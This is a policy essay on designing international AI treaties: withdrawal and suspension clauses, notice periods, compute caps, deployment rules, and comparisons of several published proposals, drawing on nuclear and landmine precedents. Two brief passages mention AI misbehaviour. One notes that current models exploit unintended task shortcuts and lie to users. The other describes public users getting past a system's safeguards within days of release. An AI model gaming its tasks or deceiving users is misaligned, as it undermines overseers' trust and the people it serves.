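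A Party that discovers cheating may not need to withdraw, because Article 60 lets it suspend the treaty for itself if another Party's serious breach radically changes every Party's position. A forbidden training run fits this description well. The Party must first notify the others and normally wait three months for objections, though Article 65 allows a shorter wait in cases of special urgency.

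A treaty remains in force for the other Parties when one state leaves, even if fewer Parties remain than were needed to bring it into force. If the United States left, the cap would still bind China until China also withdrew or suspended the treaty.

### Extraordinary events and notice periods

Many arms-control treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The wording goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A state must usually describe the events in its notice of withdrawal, but the other Parties have no power to reject its reasons. They can only use the notice period to persuade the state to stay or to prepare for its departure.

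| Agreement | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 6 months | A full explanation; no exit during an armed conflict |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936; no reason needed |
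| Finke's proposal, 2026 | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 12 months | The state must first give up its AI chips |

(Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty requires three.)

The United States used the clause in December 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty, under which it and the Soviet Union had limited their missile defences. Finke notes that President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. The threat he cited came from actors outside the treaty, and Russia could do little but object.

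### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but inspections began only in May 1992. Samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea of storing the resulting waste. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and accusing the agency of bias.

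The withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, and American diplomats then met its representatives in New York. On 11 June North Korea said it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. After another crisis, it agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

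That deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Whether North Korea ever left the NPT is still disputed. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but does not mention pausing one. If the 1993 statement amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give another three months' notice and left in April 2003. Others argue that its notice was defective and that it never left. Finke writes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal, and that the United States still considers North Korea in violation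 of the treaty. At a 2003 meeting of the treaty's parties, the chairman avoided a decision by having the conference staff keep North Korea's nameplate.

In 1993 the NPT's notice period gave diplomats time to find something North Korea wanted, and the freeze that followed lasted eight years. In 2003 North Korea gave them only one day, claiming that the rest of the notice period had already run in 1993. The NPT also did not require North Korea to give up what it had acquired as a member, including about 8,000 spent fuel rods with enough plutonium for several bombs. The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent a similar dispute over dates by requiring a state that pauses or revokes its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

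### The mine ban treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its Parties to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel landmines. Russia never joined and has used these mines widely in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Their withdrawals took effect six months later, on 27 December for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*.

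In its notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, Estonia called Russia's war an existential threat to neighbouring states and described the withdrawal as a "limited and proportionate response" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). The other Parties had no legal ground to object. Many expressed "regret" at their meeting in December 2025 (Donmez, *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*, 2025).

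Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty delays a withdrawal if the state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends. Instead, on 18 July 2025, it told the UN that it had suspended the treaty from 17 July. Its one-sentence statement, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article.

A draft Ukrainian law, described in Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. It argued that Ukraine had joined the mine ban trusting the security assurances it received in 1994, and that Russia's invasion had destroyed that basis. Human Rights Watch replied that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", so Ukraine had agreed to follow it in wartime too. The group also cited Article 73, which says that the convention does not prejudge questions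 arising from the outbreak of hostilities. That article leaves the matter to other law and does not itself forbid a suspension. The delay on wartime withdrawals is a stronger objection, since a suspension would free Ukraine from the ban during the war, and the delay stops a withdrawal from doing that.

Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland had formally objected by the end of November, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The campaign group ICBL said that negotiators in 1997 had considered and rejected a temporary exception for wars against Non-parties. In December the Parties affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", in a passage that Mine Action Review quoted. In the *Final report* (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025), they still treat Ukraine as a Party and ask it for a plan to finish destroying its stockpile.

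Five states left within eight months because of the conduct of a country outside the treaty. Finke's withdrawal clause for AI is meant to address the same danger. Their exits were lawful and orderly. The ban on leaving in wartime kept Ukraine legally bound but did not stop it from claiming to be free of the treaty. A great power that believed it was losing an AI race would probably treat a similar ban the same way. Russia had already suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023, although that treaty has no suspension clause either.

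### Finke's four months

Finke imagines that a less capable state outside his agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. A Party that gives notice at once should be free to train by the time the data centre opens, to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes twelve months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice.

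This notice period is fairly short for a treaty. Of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), roughly seven in ten require at least as much notice.

The calculation assumes that the Party notices the construction immediately. If the Party took two months to notice, the outsider would have a two-month lead. Finke also assumes a limit close to what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. Under the much lower limit of 10^24 operations, an outsider might not need to build anything, because a large cluster in an existing building could reach that limit within days.

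If one of the two leading Parties withdrew, the other could quickly follow. If the United States gave notice on 1 March, China could do so on 2 March and be free of the agreement a day after the United States. Neither would gain much of a legal head start, but both could spend the four-month notice period preparing to train models. The period would help only if diplomats used it to persuade them to stay, as they did with North Korea in 1993.

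Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no capable state remained outside the agreement. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. But the naval treaty let states leave after a fixed period, and Japan used that right. Omitting the clause would also invite an argument under Article 56 about whether the treaty implied a right to leave, so drafters who wanted to forbid withdrawal should say so in the text.

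### Giving up the chips

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to give twelve months' notice and give up its AI chips before it leaves. In Finke's scenario, an outsider's new data centre would run for eight months before the withdrawing Party was free of the agreement. In that time, 10,000 H100s could reach a hundred times the draft's ceiling.

Scher and colleagues don't see that as a reason to shorten the notice, because they want the coalition to stop the outsider, not race it. Finke agrees that AI endangers everyone, but he designed his clause to let a Party stay ahead. To choose between the two approaches, a government has to decide whether it is more afraid of AI itself or of falling behind.

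The nuclear field has a weaker version of the chip rule. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement. A chip exporter could write the same right into its contracts. If a country's chips are in data centres abroad, the coalition could switch off its access to them. The coalition could enforce the rule almost anywhere if chips stopped working without its approval, but Finke assumes that no such system exists.

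A treaty could require a state to give up its chips before withdrawing. Nobody could take the chips from the United States or China by ordinary means, and either could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. But a state that kept its chips would not have met the condition for leaving. It would legally remain a Party in breach, so the other Parties could still take countermeasures against it.

The rule would probably deter some states from joining. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, a million H100s cost about $31 billion, and a government would give up much more than the purchase price. The great powers have the most to lose, and the agreement depends on them. A country with few chips would risk little and might welcome a rule that made it harder for the great powers to leave.

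The rule could also encourage cheating. A government that expected to want its chips later might hide some of them, or break the cap in secret instead of giving notice. The rule would be hardest on an honest Party that wanted to leave because another was cheating, since it would have to give up its chips first. Suspension under Article 60 would let it keep them, unless the treaty ruled that out.

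### Planned endings

Governments may be readier to accept a cap if they know how it will end. Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed sets out criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose. START I, for example, had a term of fifteen years with possible extensions. A compute cap can end more gradually, because the Parties can raise it in steps until it no longer restricts anyone. Finke compares several conditions for raising it:

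| Condition | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute whether it has arrived | The danger may remain, and developers can prepare for a rush |
| Few or no AI incidents | Governments can count incidents | Safe use of existing models is weak evidence about larger ones, and someone could stage an incident to keep the cap |
| A single international AI project | It would reduce the pressure to race | It could become more powerful than some member states |
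| An expert finding that the risk has fallen | It addresses the danger directly | Governments may not accept the experts' judgement |

An expert council could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap. Governments might disagree with its estimate, or care more about unemployment than the council did. Finke therefore considers narrower tests, such as whether researchers can explain a model's outputs or whether attackers can defeat its safeguards. He cites a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

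Finke would set the limits at the start and leave the conditions for raising them until later. His agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the Parties could not agree on them by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. This gives a government that dislikes the limits a reason to block every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire.

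The draft by Scher and colleagues carries the opposite risk. They expect a halt to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, potentially for decades. The United States or China could use its veto on the Executive Council to keep the cap in place after the other had concluded that it was no longer needed. The government that wanted the cap lifted could then free itself from it only by withdrawing.

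Even an unchanged cap would allow more capable models over time. If training became three times as efficient each year, in five years 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today, roughly half the estimated computation behind Grok 4. Raising the cap tenfold then would add about two more years' worth of such progress at once. Smaller increases would give the Parties time to test the new models before raising the cap further. They could lower it again if the tests went badly, but that would be too late for any model already published.

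## Design choices for rules on training and on deployment

A cap on training seems to protect anyone only if it binds nearly every state able to exceed it, because a state that leaves may put every remaining Party at risk. Leaving an agreement on deployment, meaning the release and use of finished models, may lose a state little more than foreign customers. It seems that a smaller group can enforce deployment rules by controlling access to its own markets, though this claim and the one about training caps both need qualifying.

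### How many outsiders a training limit can tolerate

Suppose that each capable state outside a training cap has a 10% chance every year of producing a model that causes a global catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The risk to everyone is then:

| Capable states outside the cap | Risk over one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 2 | 19% | 88% |
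| 5 | 41% | More than 99% |

During a one-year pause, every new Party helps, and bringing in three of five outsiders would cut the risk from 41% to 19%. Over ten years, the same three accessions would make little difference, and even one remaining outsider would leave the risk at about two in three. Near-universal membership therefore matters much more for the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind than for a short pause. These figures use an invented 10% annual chance for each outsider and treat those chances as independent, which they would not be for real developers, because developers copy one another's methods.

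Most countries have too few chips to count in this calculation, as long as chip controls keep them in that position.

A training limit needs more members than a deployment rule, but compliance with it may be easier to verify. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can tell whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work, such as advancing AI research. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to supervise its use as well as further training.

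### What market access can enforce

Aviation regulators already use access to their markets to influence safety rules abroad. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico amended its aviation law, and the FAA restored its rating in September 2023.

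Inspectors can reach an aircraft when it lands, but a model can serve customers from a data centre on another continent. Italy was still able to make a foreign company change its product. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding age checks and privacy options.

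The block itself worked less well. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to get around internet blocks rose.

In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. People in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and run the model themselves. A government can put pressure on companies that want to sell in its market by threatening to block them, but this does not stop people from copying and using weights that are already public.

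A company that wants to sell in a strict market may still follow that market's rules only there. The law professor Anu Bradford, who named the "Brussels effect", argues that companies apply a strict market's rules worldwide when making separate versions would be impractical or too expensive. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple adopted it on new iPhones everywhere. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it at first did so only in the EU. Testing a model before release is like the charging port, since a company can test once and sell the same model everywhere, while filtering a model's answers is like the app stores, since the company can switch the filter off for customers elsewhere.

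The size of the market also limits what a government can demand. If a developer earns $5 billion a year in profit, 40% of it from customers in member states, it would accept rules costing up to $2 billion a year to keep those customers, but it would not give up its next model if doing so cost it most of the $5 billion.

Market rules protect people from the models they use themselves. A government can keep an untested foreign model out of its hospitals, but it cannot stop criminals abroad from using that model to attack those hospitals. It also cannot regulate a model that a foreign developer uses only internally. A deployment rule needs wide membership too if it is to protect against these cross-border harms.

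### Five proposals

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues proposes a limit on training controlled by the United States and China, which each have a veto on the Executive Council. The Council appoints a director-general for a four-year term, and only its members pay for the regular budget. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A Party accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then order more monitoring, make the Party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

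Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let frontier training continue as long as each model passed its tests. National institutes like Britain's AI Security Institute would set and revise a compute threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its internal workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the state would have to make sure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check developers' security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used.

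The treaty would ideally cover military models. It has no exemption for an international laboratory, whereas a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would let a multinational laboratory train models using more than 10^24 operations. The treaty's weak point is that each government would have to stop its own companies. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country. The United States might therefore have to accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa.

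In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole countries, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign aviation regulators. An International AI Organization would check whether each state enforced common standards on its developers. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Firms would need a licence to train above a compute threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 operations, and cloud companies could refuse to serve firms without one. Scholefield and colleagues note that the scheme could work without a treaty, since the bodies that set technical standards already influence national regulation. But it covers only civilian AI, so a defence ministry could train models that the rules would bar a company from training.

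Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), consider a framework convention, a treaty in which states agree on general aims and duties, set up a regular conference of the Parties, and leave the details to later protocols. Such treaties tend to be vague, so Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid. It would cover most AI issues loosely but contain specific duties wherever states already agree, including bans on certain dangerous systems. It would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to members' markets depend on meeting the standards. Verification would begin at once, at least in a basic form that the conference could develop.

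*Treaty-Following AI* describes a way to build some deployment rules into AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent working for a government would follow its instructions except where they would breach a chosen treaty. The technique would build on how companies already train models to follow written principles. Two governments could agree, for example, that their agents would refuse to attack the other country's critical infrastructure or to carry out uncontrolled automated AI research. Governments could then trust each other's agents even if monitoring were less intrusive. The paper also proposes treating an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not blame the software for a breach.

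A rival would still need evidence that a ministry had no second, unrestricted agent. The idea also works only if developers can make an agent obey a rule reliably. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can, noting that current models exploit unintended shortcuts in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

| | US–China draft (Scher and colleagues) | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | *Treaty-Following AI* |
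|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States needed | United States and China; open to others | United States and China | No fixed number, but large markets matter most | As many as possible; no minimum | Two or more |
| Reservations | Silent | Silent | Would arise only if states used a treaty | No rule; a warning that they could undercut the whole system | Would depend on the treaty the agents follow |
| Exemptions | Uses that the technical body considers safe | None for an international laboratory; ideally none for the military | Military AI | Criticises those in the Council of Europe's convention | Leaves aside agents run by private actors |
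| Non-parties | No chips; force as a last resort | Silent, though it favours trade and shared benefits as incentives | Restricted trade in AI products | Less access to markets and benefits | Market access could depend on agents meeting standards |
| Breach | Monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | The state must pause the model; no penalty if it refuses | Loss of certification and trade | Loss of market access or benefits | The agent refuses the instruction; the state answers for its acts |
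| Exit | Twelve months' notice, after giving up AI chips | Silent | The state would lose its certification | Silent | Would depend on the treaty the agents follow |

The two proposals that need both the United States and China do not address reservations, although a defence reservation by either country could remove most of a training cap's effect. The conditional treaty does not mention withdrawal, so its Parties would be left to argue about whether it implied a right to withdraw.

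### Three possible memberships

If only the United States and China joined, a training cap would cover most of the world's large clusters, because the two countries had about 90% of the computing capacity in the 2025 data by Pilz and colleagues. The cap would work until a third country caught up, which Scher and colleagues expect to take perhaps a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. To gain more time, the two governments would have to control chips whose makers depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States could do part of this alone, because its law already restricts some chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

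With two Parties, neither can outvote the other after a breach. Each would have to rely on its ability to resume training, and by then the cheater would already have a head start. Scher and colleagues mention, but leave out of their draft, an arrangement that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters through built-in switches. This would deter cheating, but it would also let a rival disable data centres that banks and hospitals use, so either government might refuse it even if it wanted the cap.

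Rules on deployment would add less than rules on training to an agreement between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so conditions on market access would mostly affect developers from other countries. Incident reports would still be useful.

If most countries joined without China, the coalition would have about 85% of the capacity and nearly all the best chipmaking equipment. A training cap would still fail, because Chinese models were only about seven months behind American ones by the estimate Finke used. If American developers stopped, Chinese ones could overtake them within a year, and no American government is likely to accept that. The conditional treaty would be easier to accept, since a seven-month lead leaves time to test a model but not to stop building new ones. But if testers found a danger, the United States would face the same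 choice as under a cap.

Without the United States, the coalition would have only about a quarter of the capacity. In theory it could cut off the chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands that American companies depend on, but those three governments depend on the United States for their defence and are unlikely to do so. Rules on deployment would work better, because American developers want foreign customers, but members would have to expect retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies.

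Finally, suppose that every country joins except a mid-sized one with 20,000 H100-equivalents. At half speed, its chips would perform 10^19 operations per second:

| Training compute | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues) | 28 hours |
| 10^26 | 4 months |
| 5 × 10^26 (the estimate for Grok 4) | 19 months |

Whether the cap survives depends on how much training computation it takes to make a model dangerous. If models trained with 10^24 operations are harmless, as they appear to be today, the other countries would have months to respond. They could refuse to supply the country with replacement chips and close every foreign market to its products.

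The outsider would also gain from everyone else's restraint, because as the only place where large training runs were legal, it could attract researchers and investors from around the world. The coalition could offer it money or computing time to join, but other members might then threaten to leave to get the same terms. A Party that kept 20,000 chips for military training under a valid reservation could reach the same totals just as fast.

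| Rule | United States and China alone | Wide coalition without one of them | Everyone except one mid-sized state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Holds for perhaps a couple of years | Fails | Holds if the danger begins well above what the outsider can train |
| Refusing chips to outsiders | Needs help from other chip-producing countries | Slows China; unlikely to work against the United States | Works for new chips only |
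| Testing before sale | Holds in two markets, with little effect between them | Holds in members' markets, but the United States could retaliate | Holds almost everywhere, except for published weights |
| Incident reports | Holds | Holds, but misses incidents known only to the absent power | Holds, with one gap |

### Would a limit hand the lead to rivals?

A cap that binds both leading countries keeps either from simply overtaking the other, but it would not preserve the American advantage. Under the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, about 770 H100s are enough to train the largest permitted model in a month. A country with three-quarters of the world's computing capacity would gain almost nothing from its additional chips when training new models, though it could still run existing models for far more customers.

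Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the downsides of their plan and argue that racing is worse. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% may agree, but one that puts it at 0.1% has little reason to. Testing rules disadvantage the leader less, since domestic and foreign companies would face the same tests in each member's market. American companies could still object if they had to run those tests before selling in countries where their rivals did not have to.

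### Would domestic politics block it?

The US Senate needs 67 votes to approve a treaty if all its members are present. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got 48 in October 1999. The New START treaty on nuclear arms got 71 in December 2010, after President Obama promised more than $80 billion for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. A treaty capping AI training would probably need similar concessions to the companies it restrained. In China, the standing committee of the legislature approves treaties and rarely resists the leadership, so any delay in ratification would most likely come from the United States.

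A president could avoid the Senate vote by concluding an executive agreement, but Congress would probably still have to pass laws that stopped companies from training. Courts might also rule on the matter. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. Their draft tries to limit the need for this by letting companies keep ownership of chips in monitored facilities.

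They answer the political objection by saying that leaders who understood the danger would act. Scholefield and colleagues are less confident, because voters and politicians may respond only to harm that has already happened. They therefore want companies to report incidents now, so that evidence of harm can build support for stricter rules. Incident reporting makes sense for frauds and cyberattacks, which happen often enough to count, but it would not help if the first serious incident were the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

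### Can two governments rule for everyone?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Parties outside the Council can propose amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. These Parties can attend a review conference every three years, and the Council may invite a few of them to join its discussions. Some states might respond by staying out, as happened with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe negotiated. According to Villalobos and Maas, India has not joined and Brazil did not until 2022, partly because neither took part in the negotiations.

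Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can act quickly. The Montreal Protocol shows that many countries can share power over technical limits without requiring everyone's consent. Its Parties can tighten the controls on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change binds every Party six months later, without new ratification. An AI treaty could use a similar vote to change its compute thresholds, but also require American and Chinese consent. The director-general's thirty-day emergency power could cover urgent cases if it lasted until the Parties could meet.

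Critics may also fear that governments would use the tracking of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen but consider the present course worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison depends on someone building one and managing to control it, which they think unlikely. People who do not expect superintelligence soon would be accepting the surveillance for a much smaller benefit.

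### A broad weak agreement or a narrow strict one

Imagine twenty states that all contribute to some gradual harm, such as fraud committed with AI. Five are willing to reduce it by 10 units each and fifteen by only 2:

| Agreement | Total reduction |
|---|---|
| Narrow and strict: five states, 10 units each | 50 |
| Broad and weak: twenty states, 2 units each | 40 |
| Broad, with different duties: five at 10 units and fifteen at 2 | 80 |

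An agreement with few members and strict rules is better than one with many members and weak rules, but an agreement that gives members different duties is better than either. Michael Gilligan, a political scientist, similarly argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that wide membership weakens an agreement only if all members have to follow the same policy. In an AI agreement, rich countries could therefore accept strict testing duties while others only reported incidents.

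This solution does not work for a cap on dangerous training, because the danger depends on how far the least restrained capable state goes. The narrow agreement is enough if only the five enthusiastic states can train frontier models. If one of the other fifteen can too, leaving it out or binding it to a weak duty protects no one. The case for a broad agreement on training is therefore strongest where capability has spread, which is also where such an agreement is hardest to reach.

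Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states committed to deep cooperation should often begin alone and admit others later, so that reluctant members cannot weaken the original rules. The danger for AI is that the states left out may form their own group. Villalobos and Maas describe one possible outcome, in which the United States and its allies agree on light safety rules while China leads a group of developing countries that want shared benefits and stricter controls. A developer could then choose between two sets of standards, and neither group would have inspectors in the other's data centres.

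A general convention might keep both groups in the same organisation. It also suits a technology that nobody fully understands, because governments can write the detailed rules when they know more. But Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some states may treat its minimum duties as all they need to do. Protocols can also take a long time:

| Framework convention | Protocol or later agreement | Time between their entry into force |
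|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol, on modified organisms | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources | 21 years |

The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whose work Villalobos and Maas discuss, argues that states often choose a framework convention because they cannot agree on anything more specific, and that the same disagreement then delays the protocols. A list of protocols with deadlines would make the delay more visible but could not force governments to consent.

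A weak convention would do the most harm if governments used it as a reason not to negotiate a cap, and the most good if it created things a cap would need anyway, such as a common register of data centres and staff who know how to inspect them.

### Starting with reports

Scher and colleagues describe a staged path to their agreement as an illustration, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks or hospitals. They would track chips, publish limited figures and start research on verification.

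In the second stage, each government would give the other a confidential yearly report on its most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, as well as the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. Each government would also notify the other before very large training runs. Other countries could make voluntary declarations on the same forms. The two governments would negotiate the training cap only in the third stage, while testing inspection methods on each other. The full agreement would come after that.

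Reports about chips and data centres would help to verify a later cap, because inspectors could compare a government's declarations under the cap with the reports it made before it had a reason to hide anything. But these early stages are easy to comply with, so compliance would be weak evidence that either government was ready for a cap.

Scher and colleagues warn that moving slowly lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. A published plan for a future cap would also create an incentive to buy chips and finish large models early.

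American and Soviet limits on underground nuclear tests suggest one way to reduce that incentive. In 1974 the two governments signed a treaty banning explosions above 150 kilotons, and in 1976 each said it would observe the limit although neither had ratified the treaty. They disagreed for years about how to measure each other's tests. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules.

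The United States and China could similarly agree on a temporary cap just above their largest existing training runs. It would place little burden on developers at first, but it would remove the reward for rushing to train larger models, and inspectors could practise on real data centres before the Parties lowered the cap. The nuclear treaty took sixteen years to enter into force after it was signed, and better training methods would probably make a fixed compute cap obsolete in far less time.
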